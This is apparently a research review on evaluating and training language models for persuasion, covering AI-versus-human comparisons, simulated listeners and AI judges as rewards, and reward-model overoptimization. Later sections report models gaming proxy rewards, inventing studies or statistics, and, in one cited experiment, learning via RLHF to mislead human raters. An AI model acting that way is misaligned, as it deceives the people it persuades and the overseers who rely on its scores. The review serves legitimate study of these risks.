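In a meta-analysis of seven studies, Hölbling and colleagues found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The average difference, measured in standard deviations as Hedges' g, was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If attitude ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 is half a point and the top of the interval is a little over 2 points. Both are far below the 8.2-point lead over ordinary people in the newer experiments.

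The format of the studies could explain much of this. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, usually of less than 200 words, so AI had little chance to win by writing more. The results of the experiment with restricted AI suggest that such comparisons would end in a tie. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar result from a comparison of 24 models. Models with 7 to 13 billion weights wrote messages as persuasive as people's, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly better. However, in live debates where GPT-4 could tailor its arguments to its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive.

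The meta-analysis offers only weak support for this explanation. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format, topic and model together, AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse in single messages than in conversations. But this analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, which are far too few, and it also ranked the GPT-3 generation above GPT-4. When they looked at format alone, they found no significant difference.

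Newer models may also be better at persuasion. The most recent model in the meta-analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the comparisons used GPT-3.

The task matters as well. One of the seven studies paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader argued for a particular answer. People answering alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a person when the persuader argued for the right answer, and fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a person when the persuader argued for a wrong one. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but the quiz takers stood to lose money by believing bad advice and often knew the answer already. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers.

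Claude's lead in the quiz was also about 13 points on the first question but shrank by roughly a point with each further question, while human persuaders remained just as effective throughout. The quiz takers may have learned to discount an adviser who had argued for answers they knew to be wrong. Most of these experiments measure a single conversation with a stranger, so they may make AI look more persuasive than it would be in a longer relationship.

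### Does AI's lead make human examples useless?

The argument against human demonstrations is that SFT pulls a model towards its examples, so if the model is already more persuasive than the people who wrote them, imitation should make it worse or at best do nothing. This objection is strong for a frontier model arguing about policy in text. The average conversation with a world-class debater is much less persuasive than the average conversation with AI, so it is not a gold-standard demonstration. Training on weaker answers also failed to recover the full ability of password-locked models.

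The obvious objection is that nobody has to train on average conversations. If the true quality of the debaters' conversations varies by 3 points, as assumed earlier for AI's, the best tenth would have an average effect of about

8.3 + 1.75 × 3 ≈ 13.6 points,

slightly above AI's average of 12.9. But selecting by one noisy rating per conversation would raise the average only to about 9.2. Excellent human demonstrations may well exist in the records without anyone being able to pick them out, so the limit comes from measurement as well as from human ability.

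Human examples could still help get a reluctant model to attempt the task, much as a few mediocre answers gave RL a better starting point on the password-locked models. A model that keeps presenting both sides may only need an example, such as an ordinary campaign speech, to learn that one-sided argument is expected. However, most of the models in these experiments argued their assigned side when told to, so this would help with only a minority.

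Smaller models also have more to learn from people. The coached debaters had an effect of 9.7 points, well above the 6 or so for Llama-3.1-8B with a similar British audience before any persuasion training. But that model gained little from imitating stronger models, and there is no particular reason to expect human transcripts to work better. A trainer who wants good examples for a small model can also get them from a frontier model, which is more persuasive than the debaters and costs much less.

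The case for human data is strongest for kinds of persuasion that these experiments did not test. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that human persuaders may be harder to beat when the listener already knows and trusts them. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters. Humans could have an advantage in speech too, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

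Good records of these kinds of persuasion would be even harder to verify. When a friend changes someone's mind over several months, there are no before-and-after ratings and no control group. A transcript would also omit the tone of voice and shared history that may explain much of the change.

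## Can an AI judge or a simulated listener supply the reward?

An AI judge rates a reply, while a simulated listener's change in belief serves as the reply's score. Either can assess a new reply in seconds. Training can raise both kinds of score, but none of the four experiments with simulated listeners described below tested the trained persuader on people.

### One training loop for each

An evaluator could use a judge to train a model to write speeches for a higher minimum wage as follows:

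1. The model writes four speeches from the same prompt.
2. The judge rates each speech from 1 to 5.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average from each rating and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes speeches with a positive result more likely and speeches with a negative result less likely.
5. The model writes four new speeches, and the cycle repeats.

If the ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4, the third step gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model learns only from the best and worst speeches. This procedure is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL method.

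Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a simulated listener instead. Their persuader was a small Llama model with three billion weights, and the loop went roughly like this:

1. The trainer picks a claim from about 2,700 training examples, which come mainly from online debates.
2. The listener, a Llama model with eight billion weights, starts with a stance on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.
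3. The persuader writes a message in favour of the claim.
4. The listener reads the message and chooses a stance again.
5. The reward is the new stance minus the old one, so a move from 3 to 5 earns 2.
6. Training updates the persuader's weights and leaves the listener's unchanged.

The listener's score is closer to how researchers measure persuasion in people, because it compares a view before and after the persuasion attempt. A listener can also reply, so it suits training on whole conversations. A judge is simpler, but it can give a high rating to a well-written text that changes no one's view. According to Cheng and You, researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that persuasiveness scores from models did not correlate well with human judgments.

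### How well models judge a single reply

Both loops assume that a language model reacts to an argument much as a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta for changing the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

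Raw agreement with real people would be a misleading measure of a simulated listener's success. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a 2026 experiment in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. The predictions were correct 70.7% of the time, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been correct about 79.3% of the time.

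Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Exactly half of the replies in the forum data earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% however often a model awards one. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, disagreed with the posters on 41.1% of replies. It therefore agreed on 58.9%, which gives

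κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178.

The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had an error rate of about 46% and a kappa of 0.079. Chen, Chen and Li describe all eight results as slight agreement.

Some of this disagreement must come from chance in the posters' decisions. Suppose half the replies each had a 60% chance of earning a delta and the other half a 40% chance. A judge that perfectly separated the two groups would still be right only 60% of the time, for a kappa of 0.20. On those figures, GPT-5.5's score would be close to the best possible. Nobody knows the real chances, and the researchers did not ask other people to predict the posters' decisions, which would have shown how hard the task is.

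The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the posters, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. Luck could explain part of this too, because a poster's mood affects the delta but not how two models read the same text. When the researchers repeated the test, seven of the eight models gave the same answer at least 86% of the time, so asking the same model again would not remove its errors.

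### Different reasons for changing a view

The models and people responded to different features of the replies, which is stronger evidence that they differ. Chen, Chen and Li measured features of each reply and estimated how they related to success. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature tended to succeed more often, and a ratio below 1 means less often.

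| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| New content, measured by words absent from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Inclusive words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (could be chance) | 0.90 |
| Lists and similar formatting | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |

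The biggest difference is that new content helped persuade posters but made arguments less persuasive to models. Assertive language also helped only with posters. A model trained with such a judge might learn to stay close to what the listener has already said, even when a new point would work better.

The researchers also conclude that the models responded more to formatting than the posters did, but the estimates barely support this. The two odds ratios are almost identical, and the posters' is slightly higher. The models' result was statistically significant and the posters' narrowly missed significance, probably because the analysis pooled judgments from eight models and so had far more data on the models.

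The gap between posters and models is larger for emotional appeals, but it rests on few cases. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of posters and, on average, 24.3% of models. There were only about 60 such replies (1.0% of the sample), so the 95% interval for posters is roughly 29% to 54%. There is better evidence that the models gave too much weight to credibility, such as claims of expertise. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility, about 15% of the sample, persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models.

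The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered a great deal. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite awarded a delta to about 80% of replies when it played the poster, but to about 20% when it was asked to predict the poster's decision as an outside observer. Its total error rate hardly changed, because it went from accepting too many bad replies to rejecting too many good ones. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. The same replies would therefore make a model look far more persuasive to a trainer who used the poster prompt than to one who used the observer prompt.

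The deltas are also an imperfect standard. A reply counted as a failure may have changed the poster's mind later in the exchange. The forum's users are probably younger and more politically engaged than most people, and the models knew nothing about each poster beyond the post. A simulated listener with a fuller profile might do better, but in the Serbian experiment, according to Revista Bula, telling the models more about each person hardly improved their predictions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, likewise reports that digital twins, models built to imitate particular individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

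### Why whole experiments are easier to predict

Language models do much better at predicting averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. For each experiment, they gave GPT-4 many invented participant profiles, one at a time, along with the text that real participants had read, and asked it to answer the survey question. The predicted effect was the difference between conditions in GPT-4's average answer. Across 476 effects, these predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

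GPT-4 might have remembered published results from its training data. The final version of *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the predictions of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

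These successes are compatible with the poor results on single replies, because averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the random variation in individual decisions. The experiments also tried very different things, and large differences are easier to rank than the small ones between a model's replies to the same prompt.

Averaging also cancels some of the judge's own errors. Suppose that the true persuasiveness of different strategies has a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a judge's error on any one reply has a standard deviation of 6. If the judge scores one reply per strategy, the correlation between its scores and the strategies' true persuasiveness is

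1 / √(1² + 6²) ≈ 0.16.

If it scores 100 replies per strategy and averages them, the error shrinks to 0.6 and the correlation becomes

1 / √(1² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.86.

The same judge could therefore be good at choosing between two strategies even if it is poor at choosing between two replies. An evaluator could use such a judge to narrow a long list of persuasion prompts to a few worth testing on people.

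Averaging removes only errors that vary from reply to reply. If a judge overrates every reply that appeals to authority, that strategy will rank too high however many replies the evaluator collects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a related objection in its title, that lifelike simulated answers do not show that a model can estimate an intervention's effects.

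A simulated listener can rank persuasive interventions well and still misjudge the size of their effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, by about a factor of two according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, which adds that human forecasters made the same mistake. At that rate, a simulated effect of 8 points might be only 4 points in people. Doubling every effect doesn't change the ranking, though, and La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) reports that GPT-4 usually identified which persuasive interventions would work best.

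Predictions were also less accurate on a second collection of 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many interventions, though still comparable to pooled expert forecasts. This matters for elicitation because an evaluator would want a judge to compare several approaches to the same goal. Effects that depend on the listener or the situation are also harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on field experiments in which GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time overall but did worse on studies that were about gender or took place outside Western countries.

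An AI judge that is often wrong about single replies may still be usable for training, since random errors tend to cancel over many replies. GPT-5.5 scored 59% on the forum data, and 57% was enough for Meta's advert model. But Meta's model learned from people's clicks, whereas an AI judge may have consistent preferences that people don't share, and training will pass those on to the persuader.

### Training against simulated listeners

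Cheng and You trained their small persuader with GRPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL method. Both methods used only the Llama listener in training. They then tested the persuader on that listener and on two new ones. The table gives the average change in stance on the seven-point scale after three rounds of conversation.

| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
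|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training nearly doubled the small persuader's effect on the Llama listener, bringing it close to that of a Llama model with 70 billion weights (0.44). The strongest persuader tested, DeepSeek-R1, scored much higher, at 1.27. When limited to one message, the trained persuader barely moved the Llama listener (0.03).

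The improvement carried over to both new listeners, which Cheng and You take as a sign that the persuader did not simply learn to exploit one model. However, they report no margins of error, and the gain on Qwen is small enough to be chance. The choice of listener also mattered more than the training did. The untrained persuader moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama, so its apparent ability depends largely on the listener.

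The researchers had 45 people read 149 transcripts and judge whether the Llama listener's changes of stance were reasonable, but did not measure the readers' own views. A reaction can seem reasonable and still differ from how most people would react.

### What kind of listener to simulate

Cheng and You based their design on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone with information can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a court thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and convicts if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that will incriminate every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The chance of incriminating evidence is

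0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the chance of guilt given that evidence is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. The court convicts 60% of the time although it knows exactly how the investigation works. Its belief still averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before. In this theory, a persuader can change what a rational listener does but cannot raise the listener's belief on average.

Real people often depart from this ideal. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), Cheng, Shen and colleagues built listeners from equations that psychologists and economists use to describe such departures. One of them, Grether's model, adds two exponents to the rational rule. For a question with two possible answers, it can be written as

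odds after evidence = (strength of evidence)^β × (odds before)^α.

When α and β both equal 1, this is ordinary rational updating. A β below 1 describes someone who underreacts to evidence. Suppose the court again starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A rational court multiplies the odds by 4, reaches 12 to 7, or 63%, and convicts. A court with β = 0.5 multiplies them by only √4 = 2, reaches 6 to 7, or 46%, and acquits. A prosecutor who had practised only on rational courts might stop presenting evidence too soon to convince this one.

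The cases came from the published records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which run from 1674 to 1913. Large models could follow the equations when prompted, but small ones needed RL that rewarded them for getting close to the correct belief. This reduced their error by about a quarter on settings outside the training range. The researchers then trained three small models as prosecutors. Those that practised on a mixture of listeners produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those that practised only on rational ones, and the advantage held when GPT-5-mini was the listener.

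This suggests that a varied set of simulated listeners trains a better persuader than a single rational one, at least against other models. It doesn't show that the persuader can persuade people, because crowdworkers only checked the labels for the evidence. In a separate test, the researchers estimated each historical judge's parameters from past verdicts. Stronger models given those parameters matched real verdicts more often than models told to adopt a persona, by about 5 to 9%. This gives some support for the simulated listeners, but the real judges had heard human prosecutors and witnesses in a courtroom.

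### Scoring every turn

If a conversation is scored only at the end, the trainer cannot tell which replies worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to fix this by reading the listener's belief after every turn. Their listener was Qwen3-14B, given a psychological profile that might make it defend its identity or resist any hint of pressure. The persuader, the smaller Qwen3-4B, saw only the conversation, not the profile.

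After each turn, the system copied the conversation and asked the copy three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open to the proposal. The system did not wait for a written answer. It read the probabilities that the listener model assigned to "yes" and "no" and subtracted one from the other, then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the conversation. If B_t is the average of the three differences after turn t, the reward for that turn is

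(B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2.

A move from −0.2 to 0.4 therefore gives a reward of 0.3. Because the reward depends on the change in B rather than its level, the persuader gets no credit for a listener who was receptive from the start. The rewards for a whole conversation add up to half the total change in B, so extra turns alone don't increase the total.

The listener's final decision also contributed to the score, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. An AI judge read the transcript and added or subtracted up to 2 points for strategy. Liu and colleagues tested each version on 120 new scenarios, such as medical decisions and disputes at work.

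| Persuader | Listener accepted fully |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training | 25.8% |
| Trained on the final decision | 24.2% |
| Trained on the final decision and the judge's score | 35.8% |
| Trained on both of these and the turn-by-turn rewards | 52.5% |
| Trained on the turn-by-turn rewards alone | 19.2% |

The gain came mostly from listeners who would otherwise have remained undecided, and rejections did not fall. The trained persuader usually opened with questions about the listener's concerns, then offered a concrete plan and asked for a decision. The turn-by-turn rewards helped only at a moderate weight. When the researchers doubled that weight, full acceptance dropped to 30.0%, because the persuader made the listener more receptive without getting it to agree. The researchers did only one training run at each weight, so some of these differences may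 be luck.

In a smaller test, the persuader won full acceptance from 75% of listeners played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was used in its training. It did better than the untrained persuaders tested with both models. But every listener had the same profile and followed the same rules. One rule made a listener permanently resistant to any approach that the persuader had used more than twice without progress, a threshold the researchers chose. A persuader can learn such rules and do well against any model that follows them. Liu and colleagues say that transfer to people remains an open question.

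### When the reward is itself a prediction

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a persuader to ask for donations to Save the Children, with a Mistral model playing the donor. At each turn, a separate network predicted the donor's personality from the latest exchange, and the persuader used this prediction to help choose one of 27 strategies. The system then usually replied with a matching sentence from the human conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected.

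The reward came from the predictions of three small networks, not directly from the simulated donor's decision. The networks were trained on the human conversations to predict whether the donor would agree, how much they would give and whether they would change their mind. Their predictions were poor, explaining 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% (indistinguishable from zero) in agreement.

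Persuaders that used the personality guesses generally earned higher total rewards over 240 test conversations. But the test rewards were also predicted, so the result mainly shows that the persuaders had learned what the networks scored highly. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors could have affected the training. The simulation also had problems, such as a sample conversation in which the simulated donor slips into the fundraiser's role and asks whether giving $2 would feel comfortable.

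| Experiment | Reported gain | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Change in stance rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the training listener | Rated whether the listener's reactions were reasonable |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.5% to 12% more belief change than training on rational listeners only | Checked evidence labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Full acceptance rose from 35.8% to 52.5% with turn-by-turn rewards | Nothing in the persuasion tests |
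| Zeng and colleagues | Generally higher predicted rewards with personality guesses | Supplied the older conversations used for training |

Three of the four experiments tested the persuader on a listener model it had not trained against, and it usually did well. This would be stronger evidence if language models made independent mistakes. Chen, Chen and Li found that models agree with each other more than with people, so a persuader that has learned to exploit a weakness common to language models would also pass this test.

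### Debates with human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI debaters on both human and language-model judges, although with a different aim. Two models argued over several rounds for different answers to the same question. They also swapped answers so that the order of speaking would not favour one side. As the title indicates, more persuasive debaters helped judges reach the right answer.

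That study asked whether debate could help people supervise models that know more than they do. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) took up the same question by training a model to debate against itself. The judge answered questions about a story it could not read, relying on what the debaters told it. Models that were better at winning also tended to produce debates that were more useful for finding the right answer, though the relationship was small but statistically significant.

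Persuading someone about the minimum wage is closer to the alternative that Arnesen and colleagues tested, in which a single model argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. This was less useful to the judge than debate, and they give three reasons: the judge does not learn how strong the other answer is, cannot compare the arguments side by side, and is easier to exploit when nobody points out a misleading claim. An evaluator who trained a persuader on such a judge would lose the main protection that debate offers. Adding an opponent would restore some of that protection, but the evaluator would then be measuring skill at debate, which may differ from skill at changing a listener's mind in private.

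Newer evidence from people also casts some doubt on the link between persuasiveness and truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how persuasive AI and human advisers were when they argued for true and false answers. Arguing for the truth helped AI advisers less than it helped human ones. This may be because the AI advisers were more persuasive in general, in which case the advantage of truth could shrink further as persuaders improve. Another possible explanation is that models argue best for answers they were already likely to give, whether or not those answers are right.

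The debate experiments show that people can benefit from arguments by persuasive models when a question has a correct answer. They do not measure attitude change on questions without one. GPT-4's success at predicting experiments shows that simulated participants can help rank interventions that people designed, but not what happens when a model trains on the simulated reactions. The four RL experiments trained on such reactions, then evaluated the result using more language models or predicted rewards. They show that RL makes a small model better at moving simulated listeners. It is still unknown how much of that gain would appear in a conversation with a person.

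## What goes wrong when a model is optimized against a stand-in for persuasion?

A model trained to argue for a higher minimum wage may score better during training because it has become more persuasive, or because it has learned what its judge rewards. Chen, Chen and Li found that AI judges give credibility more weight than people do, so the model might raise its score by claiming to be an economist at the start of every reply, without changing real listeners' minds.

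If the scores come from people, the model may learn to raise their ratings without changing their beliefs. After talking with a polite chatbot, a listener may rate their agreement at 60 instead of 50 because disagreeing feels rude, or because the chatbot kept pressing for a concession. The model may also persuade people in ways nobody wanted, such as by inventing a study in which a higher minimum wage eliminated no jobs.

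Pleasing the judge and collecting polite agreement are both proxy gaming, because the score rises without a matching change in what people believe. When a model persuades people with an invented study, however, the score is correct because they did change their minds. The falsehood is a side effect of rewarding only attitude change.

### How each failure distorts the estimate

| What the model learned | Estimate from the training score | Estimate from a later test on people |
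|---|---|---|
| To please the judge | Too high | Too low, because training brought out the wrong skill |
| To collect polite agreement | Too high | Too high if the test uses the same ratings |
| To persuade with falsehoods | About right for persuasion by any means | About right for persuasion by any means, too high for honest persuasion |

Training a model to score well with a judge can lead evaluators to underestimate its persuasive ability. If the model learns what the judge rewards instead of how to persuade people, an evaluator who tests it on people and finds no gain may wrongly conclude that it had no more ability to elicit. Training could even make the model less persuasive. AI judges marked down the new content that helped to persuade forum posters, so training on such a judge could remove some of a model's best arguments.

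Polite agreement is harder to detect because it appears in the human data itself:

measured effect = change in belief + polite agreement

Suppose a model has a measured effect of 8 points before training, 7 from changes in belief and 1 from participants agreeing out of politeness. If training adds 3 points of politeness, the measured effect rises to 11, although the model is no more persuasive. Comparison with the control group cannot correct for this, because nobody argued with its members and they had no one to please.

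Politeness probably accounts for only part of the effects measured so far. Hackenburg and colleagues still found part of GPT-4o's effect a month later, when participants had no chatbot to be polite to, although some may have repeated their earlier ratings from memory. In the petition experiments, people also gave their names and email addresses. But the models in those studies were mostly following prompts. A model trained for many rounds on people's ratings would have far more chances to learn to raise them through flattery or pleading.

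Falsehoods distort the estimate only if the evaluator wants to know how well the model argues from the truth.

### How far can a trainer push a reward model?

Training on a flawed reward often helps at first, because most early changes that raise the score also help with the real target. Later, the model starts to exploit the reward's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this pattern, known as overoptimization, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

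Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against one of these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

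Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The average runs over answers that the new model writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new model were e (about 2.7) times as likely as the old one to write each of its answers, the divergence would be 1 nat. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward followed

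best-of-k selection: d(a − b × d)

RL: d(a − b × log d)

Here a describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Both constants depend on the reward model. Under best-of-k selection, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under RL, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

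For best-of-k selection, the divergence depends only on k:

KL = log k − (k − 1)/k

With 12 candidates this is 2.48 − 0.92 ≈ 1.57 nats, and with 20 it is 3.00 − 0.95 ≈ 2.05 nats. The last column of the table applies the formula with invented values, a = 2 and b = 0.5, because nobody has estimated a and b for persuasion.

| Candidates (k) | KL in nats | d | True reward if a = 2 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
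| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.32 |

Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 and 20 candidates per turn with their persuasion reward model. If these invented numbers applied, they would have seen only the rising part of the curve. Gao and colleagues tested their own formula with as many as 60,000 candidates.

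Choosing among 12 candidates at each of seven turns gives the reward model far fewer chances to be badly wrong about a reply than a single choice among 60,000, because it scores only 84 replies. The total divergence is still slightly larger, at about 11 nats, because the divergences from each turn add up. That total would matter more if the reward model's error were the same at every turn, for instance if it always gave the longest reply the highest score.

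Tests on people have therefore covered only mild optimization against persuasion reward models. Zeng and colleagues used RL against predicted donations but never tested the result on real donors. Meta trained its advert model with RL and tested it live, but the reward model predicted clicks rather than attitude change. Nobody knows how much optimization it takes before attitude change peaks and starts to fall. Using a reward model to choose among 12 replies increased persuasion by a third, but this does not show that RL against the same reward model would be safe.

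### Why the true reward falls

Noise alone would not make the true reward fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then

expected gain in true reward = gain in proxy × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the proxy's errors are only random noise, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. The same could happen with facts in a persuasion reward model. If listeners' opinions shifted more in conversations with 20 claims than in those with 5, the model might give its highest score to a reply with 100 claims, which nobody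 would finish reading.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more data held up better. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the model being optimized mattered less than the researchers had expected. A model with six billion weights peaked at nearly the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. But they tried only those two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may break down for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

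Training directly on pairs of answers does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits DPO-style methods, which use no separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so training an eight-billion-parameter persuader on pairs of arguments calls for caution.

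### How much does more human data buy?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as picking good responses from a large pool whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of the pool that suits a given prompt, then

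gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain is limited by how far the model can move or by how much information the data contains, whichever is smaller. At a divergence of K = 1.57, the limit is 1.77σ. Choosing the best of 12 replies with a perfect judge would gain 1.63σ, so best-of-k selection comes close to the limit for its divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gain that each smaller model could support grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth as √M fitted much worse, at 80.3%.

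Either way, data has steeply diminishing returns. If the rule held for persuasion, ten times the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used would raise the achievable gain by only

√(log 562,830 / log 56,283) ≈ 1.10,

or about 10%, while wages would rise from about £101,000 to about £1 million. This is a rough guide, since those conversations came with ratings rather than comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

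Persuasion data is also noisier than theirs. In their noisy experiments, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, and the gain still grew slowly with more data, though the fit was looser. If quality varies by 3 points and single ratings by another 18, as assumed earlier, about 45% of comparisons between two conversations would favour the worse one.

### When people approve of wrong answers

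Gao and colleagues could not observe what happens when the human evaluators have weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the questions, the researchers ran RL against two reward models in turn. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

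The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they were right. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RL | Wrong outputs accepted after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
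| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. They invented more convincing statistics, picked supporting passages selectively and stopped contradicting themselves. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the raters' own tests. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RL (558 seconds compared with 540), so lack of effort does not explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

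This is proxy gaming if the goal is correct answers, but to an evaluator of persuasion it looks more like success by unwanted means, because the model got better at making people believe something. Raters lost money when they agreed with a wrong answer, so they probably weren't just being polite. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a reward built from past human judgments can make a model more convincing to new people, even under full RL. However, the models were small, and accepting one of two answers after three minutes is very different from changing a political opinion.

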